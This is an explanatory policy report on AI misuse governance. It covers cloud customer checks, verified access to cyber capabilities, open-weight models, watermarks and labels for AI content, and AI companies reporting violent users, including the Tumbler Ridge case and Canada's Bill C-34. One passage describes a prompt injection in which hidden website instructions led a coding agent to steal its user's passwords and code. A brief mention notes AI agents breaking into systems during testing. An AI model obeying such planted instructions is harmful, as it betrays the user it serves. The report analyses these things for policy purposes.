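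Egan and Heim prefer this to banning Chinese customers from American clouds. A provider can end a rental at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. They also expect evasion, since a developer might split its work among several providers to stay below the threshold. Providers would therefore need to exchange information, and the government would have to explain how they can do so without breaking competition law. The threshold would also have to change as developers learn to train models with less computing power.

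The scheme would do little about the fraudster who sends fake bank messages, because he uses a finished model instead of training one, and Egan and Heim's proposal doesn't cover running finished models. Their checks would help identify an organisation building its own dangerous model.

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included being aware that this was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the requirement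 by choosing not to investigate.

The i2Coalition, an industry group, objected in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that the rule's scope and standards were unclear. Most of its members are small or medium-sized firms, for which a new identification programme is a larger burden than it is for Amazon or Microsoft.

The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. That day, Allison and Triolo (2024) wrote in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that they expected final rules before the end of the year, but none followed. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists no step after the consultation. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, states that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers. It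 gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists discovered this by reading Chinese procurement documents.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

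According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions. To comply, a data centre must find out who owns its large customers, so the rule indirectly requires some identity checks. It does not cover a criminal in Ohio or France who rents a few chips.

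### Verified access to the strongest capabilities

Even without a law, AI developers have started to reserve some capabilities for users who prove who they are and why they need them. The clearest examples are in cybersecurity, where refusing every dangerous request would also leave defenders without help.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that, as of May, the standard GPT-5.5 model refused when a customer asked for a working exploit of a published flaw. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender but would not run it against a live system. That required GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a small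 group of approved partners. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the standard model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users by default | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No limit for organisations | Two days |
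| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

An individual applicant must have a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its registration details and, for the second tier, evidence of real security work, such as professional accreditation or a recent test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. Extortion, mass destruction of data and some other activities remain forbidden at every tier.

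Restricting access mostly burdens honest users. Freelance testers can't get Red Team Access, however good their records. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of demand, a delay that doesn't affect attackers who already have a model that will help them.

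Participants also lose some privacy, because they generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although some organisations have an exemption. Identity checks have spread beyond security work. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* reported that ordinary Claude users might have to show a passport or driving licence for some functions. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks, while Anthropic remains legally responsible for the data, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Anthropic has promised to use the data only to confirm identity and not to train its models, but users have to take that on trust, and a collection of passport scans could be a target for thieves.

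Criminals can obtain many other people's identities. In the Russian espionage case, the attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had described criminals using AI to run services that supply synthetic identities. Requiring a live selfie makes a stolen document harder to use, but such checks can fail, and the records then lead investigators to an innocent person.

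A genuine identity doesn't prove good intentions. One attacker in the September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Such rewards could make an attacker look like a successful independent researcher.

Verification is therefore most useful alongside monitoring and account security. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys from 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would have shortened the attack that ran for three weeks on one stolen key, unless the thieves could also steal the replacements. If a verified customer misuses a model, the company can give the police a name, which makes the threat of a penalty more credible.

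### Models without a host

Every measure described so far depends on a company that controls the user's access to the model. If a fraudster runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there is no such company, and he can be counted in threat reports only if an investigator finds traces of the model in an attack.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this a serious gap in New York's new law on frontier models. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. They find this more worrying than the break-ins by AI agents during testing that alarmed policymakers that summer. In those break-ins, a company was at least running the model and could stop it.

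Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model often can't see what goes wrong. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where someone deploys it, as well as by the computing power used to train it. A criminal won't report himself, but a business whose systems he attacks could report what it saw, and so could a company that finds him using its servers.

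According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU AI Act also places its most demanding duties against misuse on developers of the largest general-purpose models. These developers must assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and protect the model from theft. The Act addresses misuse at the deployment stage "only indirectly". Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, and some deployers have narrower duties, such as disclosing deepfakes. Deployers don't have to anticipate new ways someone might use an agent maliciously.

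This omission matters most when an attacker hijacks an honest organisation's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a website with hidden instructions that caused Google's Antigravity coding agent to steal its user's passwords and code. A deployer could reduce that danger by limiting what its agents can open and send, but the developer of an open-weight model can't set those limits for every organisation that downloads it.

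The law can still reach some misuse of open-weight models, because many people who use these models don't run them on their own computers. The largest models need more memory than an ordinary computer has, so people rent chips or pay a service to run the model for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing providers should have legal obligations in the development and deployment of AI. A service that runs an open-weight model for its customers could check identities, screen requests and ban accounts, much as Anthropic does. A company that only rents out chips could still cut off a customer after a credible complaint.

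Websites that host models for download could also have a duty to verify uploaders, remove versions altered for fraud or abuse, and keep a record of what they removed. This would make harmful versions harder to find, though it would not delete the copies people already have.

These duties would need a different trigger from the one Egan and Heim proposed, because running a model to commit fraud takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. Checking everyone who rents a single chip would burden many students and small firms to catch a few criminals. A duty on services that offer ready-to-use models would be easier to justify, since those services handle the requests.

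None of this applies to a model small enough to run on a laptop. The last effective control over such a model is the developer's decision to publish it. Gardhouse and colleagues see some promise in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes restricting access at first and widening it only after evidence of safe use. A developer that hosts its model can restrict access again if use later proves unsafe, but it can't take back parameters that people have already downloaded.

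## Does labelling AI-made content prevent deception?

A fraudster who runs a model on his own laptop still has to get his fakes to other people. Provenance marking is meant to help those people judge what they receive by giving AI-made content a visible label, a hidden signal or a signed record of its origin.

### Labels, watermarks and signed records

A visible label is a caption, icon or logo, or a spoken notice for audio. The generator can add it to everything it produces, or the publisher can add it later. It is the only common technique that viewers can notice without software. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, point out that viewers may not understand such labels and many customers want images with no sign of AI on them.

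A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. In an image, the software makes tiny changes to the pixels, or shapes the random noise from which the model builds the picture. In text, the pattern has to be in the choice of words. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic based its own watermark on the same approach, and announced in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would carry it. The method has three steps:

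1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the software draws several candidates from the tokens the model considers likely.
2. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, gives each candidate a random-looking score. The candidates meet in a knockout tournament, where the higher score wins.
3. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores of a finished text. Their average is higher in watermarked text than in ordinary writing.

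Suppose, to simplify, that every score is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 ones. If the watermark raises their share to 60%, the text contains about 120, which ordinary text would reach roughly once in 350 cases. With 400 tokens, the watermarked text has about 240 ones, which ordinary text would reach only about once in 25,000 cases. Longer passages are therefore much easier to recognise. The watermark also requires more than one plausible next token. In computer code there is often only one, so the candidates are identical and the tournament changes nothing.

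Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it recognised 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. It did little better than guessing on code. The watermark affected prose quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed. One model solved programming problems equally well with and without the watermark, while the other's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

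Google's and Anthropic's own systems may perform better or worse, but outsiders can't run this comparison on them. They also can't check Anthropic's statement that its watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. A company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding the key that fits, with no visible change to the text. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys. They also warn about false accusations. If a student writes an essay and asks Claude to polish it, the result can carry the watermark, so a positive test can't show whether Claude wrote the essay or only edited it. Anthropic plans to offer a public detector, but the student would have to dispute its result with Anthropic.

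Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The best-known standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are presented to users as Content Credentials. A camera or an image generator records what made the file. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. The viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key and looks up the signer on a list of trusted ones. An editing program can add its own signed entry, so the record can cover a photograph's history from the camera to the newspaper. A valid signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has altered the signed content since, but the scene in the photograph may still be staged.

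All these marks can be lost or removed, which limits what anyone can conclude when they are missing.

| Technique | Who adds it | Who can read it | What its absence proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The generator's developer or the publisher | Anyone who sees or hears the content | Nothing about its origin, since the publisher may have had no duty to label it or may have ignored the duty |
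| Watermark | Usually the generator's developer | Anyone with access to the right detector | Only that this detector found no match for its own key |
| Signed metadata | The camera, generator or editing program | Anyone with checking software | Only that the file has no signed record, which is also true of most genuine photographs |

### The developer's mark and the deployer's label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides transparency duties between developers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, developers must ensure that software can recognise the images, audio, video and text their systems generate as AI-generated. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December. Source code is exempt, so the detector's poor results on code matter less legally than Nemecek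 and colleagues assume.

A deployer that publishes a deepfake must tell the audience that it is AI-made or AI-altered, no later than when they first see or hear it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If an advertising agency generates a video of a famous actor praising a car, the file must contain the developer's hidden mark, and the agency must add a notice that viewers can perceive without special tools. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

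Satire and fiction need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance (a spell-check doesn't count) and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt people who use AI for purely personal purposes from labelling their deepfakes, even if they post them on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. The labelling requirement would therefore seem to cover a fraudster who makes his living with cloned voices but not someone who fakes a politician's speech as a hobby.

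Social media companies that only carry other people's content are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and help users recognise AI-made material, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. The marking duty applies to someone who turns an open-weight model into a working image generator, even a free one, but not to someone who publishes only the model.

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with Article 50. The article requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and no single technique yet meets all four requirements for content that may spread online. The code therefore calls for at least two layers of marking for most content, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). IPTC (2026), a news media standards body, identifies these layers as signed metadata and a watermark, and considers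 C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Developers must also provide a free way to check content for their marks.

At present, a fact-checker with a suspicious picture has to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a common way of finding the right detector. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI, which all offer image generators, were not on the list. These three companies must still obey the law, and have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

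### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and put more of the work on platforms. Companies that generate content must add hidden labels to the file's metadata and, for material that could mislead the public, visible ones too. People who post AI-made content must declare it. Platforms then check each file and label it as AI-made if the metadata shows this, possibly AI-made if only the user has declared it, or suspected AI-made if the platform finds other traces. This scheme can cover hobbyists, whom Article 50 leaves out. But it is more intrusive because platforms must examine everything people post, and their guesses about unmarked files can be wrong.

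California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio but not text. Developers must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation. A 2025 amendment moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act. It also requires large platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users from 1 January 2027. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let buyers add such data when they take a picture or record a video.

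The camera rule is unusual because it helps people mark authentic material. Otherwise, the Californian law depends on the developer's cooperation, much as the European one does. It also lets users choose whether to add a visible label, so someone who wants to deceive can leave it off.

### How many generators add marks?

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied. They chose ten from companies that had built their own models, thirty apps and websites that mostly used other companies' models, and ten from Hugging Face. They prompted most of the generators for a harmless picture of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the code and the companies' documentation for marks.

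They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both. Nine systems had visible labels, but users of five could avoid them by changing a setting or paying for a subscription.

In the audit, eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs showed no trace of the watermark those developers use. The audit may have missed some watermarks, because the testers could check only for those with a public detector. Still, it suggests that regulators will find it easier to get compliance from a few large developers than from the many small apps. Only three of the 40 app, web and in-house providers in the sample were based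 in the EU.

Platforms also have to show viewers the mark in a file. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), the Washington Post posted an AI-made video that carried Content Credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. One video is a small test, but the news site Indicator found a similar result that month, with five platforms correctly labelling about 30% of 516 AI-made posts. Both tests came before the European and Californian duties began. They explain why California is adding a duty for platforms, and suggest that most developers could comply with Article 50 while viewers notice little difference.

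### What do labels do to belief?

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the accuracy of news headlines and said whether they would share them. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its accuracy ratings and participants' willingness to share it, but it did so whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline as false.

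In a study of AI labels on headlines, participants assumed that AI had written the labelled stories without human supervision. A newspaper that disclosed using AI to shorten an accurate headline would therefore lose trust, while a liar who wrote his own headlines would avoid the label and the distrust it brings. The label gives people a reason to be careful, but doesn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. The study measured what people said they would do after reading headlines, so people scrolling through videos may react differently.

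Even viewers who believe a warning that a video is fake may be unable to disregard what they saw. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. The video still influenced how most of them judged the person's guilt, including many who said they believed the warning. The samples were small, and some people may have thought the task required them to use the video. But the result suggests it is risky to assume that a labelled deepfake is harmless to the person it shows.

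The case against relying on labels is even stronger for sexual images. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude picture of her is humiliated even if every copy is labelled "made with AI". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore forbids supplying AI systems whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also forbids supplying a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the developer hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Deployers may not use any system to make such images.

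The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (iMagazine, *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami*, 2026). The Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so the ban probably works mainly through the companies that supply "nudification" apps. A teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate at home would fall under national criminal law.

### Unlabelled fakes and doubted originals

Labels can also make unlabelled content more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their experiment with 5,271 people, fact-checkers' warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them. But people who saw these warnings rated false headlines without one as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines.

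In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Participants who saw no warnings would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16% for false headlines with a warning and rose to 36% for those without. Marking some true headlines as verified removed this increase, and the figure for unmarked false headlines fell to 27%. Readers could then see that an unmarked headline had not been checked.

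AI labels could mislead people in the same way, even if viewers reason sensibly. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 videos. Honest people made 150 of them with AI, deceivers made another 50 with AI, and the remaining 800 are genuine. Without labels, the chance that a given video is AI-made is 20%. If all the honest makers label their work, 850 videos remain unlabelled and only 50 of those are AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made is about 6%. Viewers then have good reason to think an unlabelled video is probably real. Yet the chance that it is an attempt to deceive them has risen from 5% to about 6%, because labelling removed only honest videos from the unlabelled group. Viewers who become less wary of unlabelled videos are therefore easier to fool than they were without labels.

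As people learn that convincing fakes exist, they may also stop believing real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend, because a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is a deepfake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested such claims in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal and then read an invented response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. This tactic worked when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had watched a video of it.

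The denial failed against video, which is reassuring, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available. The same denial might work better today if viewers have since come to trust recordings less.

Labelling AI-made content can't refute a claim that a real video is fake, because a missing label doesn't prove that the video is real. Signed metadata can help. If a news photographer's camera signs a video as it records, her editor can show a court or a suspicious reader which device made it and that nobody has altered it since. The photographer has a reason to keep this record intact because she wants people to believe her footage, whereas a deceiver has a reason to leave a label off. Provenance records are therefore more promising for proving that material is authentic than for catching fakes.

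Signed records would work best for people with suitable equipment and an interest in using it, such as newsrooms, courts and public authorities. A bystander who films a police beating on an old phone will have no signed record. If audiences come to expect one, the officers' lawyer could use its absence to cast doubt on genuine footage. Courts and journalists would still need other evidence, such as witnesses and recordings from other angles. A signed record may also identify the person who made it, which could endanger someone filming under a repressive government. The European code encourages signatories to add information about a file's history, but asks them to leave out privacy-sensitive details unless these are strictly necessary or the user requests them.

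## When should an AI company warn the police about a user?

When a chatbot user is planning to attack someone, the company that runs the chatbot may be the only other party that knows. It already screens conversations for misuse and can ban the user's account. Whether it should also call the police became an urgent question in Canada in February 2026.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

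Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025, the company's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and employees reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but told no one, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

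British Columbia sued OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The complaint reads, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province also accuses OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when its protections were inadequate. No court has tested these claims.

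The allegation about the reviewers changes what the case is about. If they saw no serious danger, the dispute is over whether OpenAI's threshold was too high or its staff applied it badly. If they asked for a call to the police and a manager overruled them, the reviewers had already given the company the judgement it needed.

OpenAI's brief public reply to the lawsuit expressed sympathy and promised to keep working with governments and the police, but did not address that allegation. A week before the province sued, the company asked a court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answers that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States. Witnesses to the shooting had announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September.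 The province's premier blamed OpenAI for these, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI has never revealed what Van Rootselaar wrote or how ChatGPT replied. The province asked for the chat history, and Sharma says the company refused. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether a careful reviewer would have called the police. If the claimants' cases reach discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, they may still obtain the chat history.

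OpenAI has since said that under its new referral rule, it would report the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary wrote that experts in mental health, behaviour and policing had helped the company loosen the rule, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

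O'Leary said only that the work with these experts dated from "several months ago". Global News asked when the rule had changed and got no answer. If it changed before 10 February, OpenAI already had a rule that would have led it to report Van Rootselaar, and rechecking old bans might have produced a warning in time. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would recheck earlier cases under its new standards. The company did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

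### The therapist's duty to protect

Courts have faced a similar question about psychotherapists. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did so briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

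Her parents sued. American law doesn't usually require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient is one of them. If a therapist concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, or should conclude this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

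In 1980 the same court refused to extend the duty to threats with no identifiable victim, and California's legislature later restricted therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The duty probably would not apply if a patient talked about shooting people at some unspecified place and time.

An AI company knows much less about its users than a therapist knows about a patient. A therapist meets the patient in person, knows some of his history, and can ask what he meant. An OpenAI employee reads a stranger's messages and may not be sure of his real name or country. The stranger may be writing a crime novel or testing the filter. But the company has a word-for-word record, sometimes covering months, and can hire clinicians to read it, as OpenAI now does for difficult cases.

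It is also unclear whether a company has the kind of relationship with its users that the duty requires. The court held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty, even though they had detained Poddar and knew about her, so knowing about a danger is not enough. OpenAI could compare itself to those officers. The families could reply that ChatGPT took part in the conversation, and that many people confide in a chatbot much as they would in a therapist.

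One of the judges, Stanley Mosk, doubted that even therapists could predict violence reliably. He would have limited the duty to cases where the therapist actually predicted violence, excluding those where the therapist only should have. His version suits AI companies better than the majority's. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't recognise every future killer, but once its trained reviewers have read the messages and concluded that someone may well kill, its position is close to that of a therapist who has predicted violence. If British Columbia can prove what it alleges about the reviewers, its case would be close to this situation.

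Mosk's rule would give companies a reason not to employ reviewers or ask for their opinions, so a law based on it would also have to require the review. A call to the police may also achieve little. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* made one, and the officers let Poddar go. If courts hold OpenAI to such a duty, they will have to decide whether a call would have saved lives in Tumbler Ridge.

### One real alert in ten thousand

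A therapist may have a few dozen patients, few of whom will ever threaten anyone. At the scale of a chatbot, even a very accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 1 billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and that its software flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The software would flag 99 attackers and about 1 million other people.

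True alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alerts: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one alert in 10,000 concerns a real attacker. If the company forwarded every alert, the police would have a million innocent people to investigate along with 99 attackers, and no way to tell them apart.

Human review removes most false alarms. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the attackers among the alerts and clear 99% of everyone else. Reviewing a million alerts at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people, which a large company can afford.

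The company can also raise its threshold by flagging only conversations that mention a target, a method and a time. Suppose this stricter screen catches 50 of the 100 attackers and wrongly flags 0.001% of everyone else.

| Procedure | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen, no review | 99 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Original screen, then review | 89 | 11 | 10,000 |
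| Stricter screen, no review | 50 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Stricter screen, then review | 45 | 55 | 100 |

With the stricter screen and human review, nearly one in three reports is correct, but more than half of the attackers go unreported. If the company keeps the reviewers but returns to the original screen, it reports 44 more attackers and 9,900 more innocent people, or about 225 innocent people for each extra attacker. OpenAI's new rule moves in this direction, although nobody outside the company knows its real numbers.

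Whether it is acceptable to make 225 mistaken reports to find one attacker depends on how the police respond. If an officer phones or visits to ask a few questions, many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting. But if armed officers break down the door, innocent people may die.

Real results would probably be worse than those in the table. Some attackers never mention their plans to a chatbot. The reviewers read the same messages as the software, so they may repeat its mistakes, such as taking a novelist's realistic murder plot for a real plan. The figure of a hundred attackers is also a guess, and if there were only ten, a much smaller share of the reports would be correct.

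The arithmetic is a strong argument against sending every alert to the police. It is a weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025, because the company had already picked out this account and its employees had read the conversations. At that stage the company has to weigh the danger that one person poses, and the million false alarms are no longer relevant. A reasonable rule would be to call the police when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and believes someone's life is in serious danger, even if the user has not named a date or a victim.

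### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. The bill would ban social media accounts for children under 16 and regulate chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy. The chatbot rules would cover services with more users than a threshold the government will set later, and smaller services could be added if they pose a significant risk.

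Operators of these chatbots would have a "duty to act responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content, such as incitement to violence, or encourages users to kill or injure themselves or others. They would also have to give users a way to report failures and a person to contact.

The duty includes a crisis protocol. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the protocol as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

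The threshold for interrupting a conversation can be much lower than the threshold for calling the police, because a mistake does less harm. A novelist whose chatbot offers her a helpline loses a minute or two. But someone who has decided to kill can ignore the helpline, and the protocol does not alert anyone else.

The bill requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about a user, but it does not require companies to make these reports. The guidelines would cover cases where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is much lower than the credible and imminent planning OpenAI looked for in June 2025, though the Commission could narrow the circumstances in its guidelines. The bill also allows later regulations to impose further measures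 for users who express violent intentions, which might include mandatory reports.

Companies would have to tell the Commission what criteria, "if any", they use to decide when to contact the police. They would also have to report how often they did so, which agencies they told and in what circumstances. They would publish most of this in a digital safety plan, leaving out the circumstances of each report and anything that could harm an investigation. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Even so, Canadians could learn what a company's rule is before a massacre rather than after one. The Commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, a court could fine a company up to C$20 million or 5%. Due care would be a defence in both cases.

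Canada and the United States already require online companies to notify the authorities when they learn of child sexual abuse images on their services. Those images are illegal in themselves, and software can match many of them to known copies almost without error. Deciding whether to report a violent message requires predicting what its writer will do, which is a reason for the bill's more cautious approach.

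California and New York both require operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. California's law also requires operators to publish the protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they made. Neither law requires a company to call the police about a user who threatens someone else. US federal law on stored communications lets providers disclose messages voluntarily when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury.

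Bill C-34 is not yet law. By 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) complains that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to regulations and to a Commission that does not exist. He quotes an opposition MP who said the government estimates that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules or guidance. Companies are therefore unlikely to have guidelines on calling the RCMP before 2028.

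### Surveillance and the fear of confiding

An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that vague duties and large penalties will push AI companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. The incentives do favor reporting, because a company that fails to report a killer may face lawsuits and a national scandal, but it faces few consequences for reporting 225 innocent people, especially if those people never find out.

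Supporters of the bill can reply that it doesn't oblige companies to search proactively for harmful content, and that the Commission must consider privacy when it writes its guidelines. The first reply is weak for chatbots, because a service can't interrupt everyone who expresses a violent intention unless its software checks every conversation. The bill also exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot, which many users regard as just as private.

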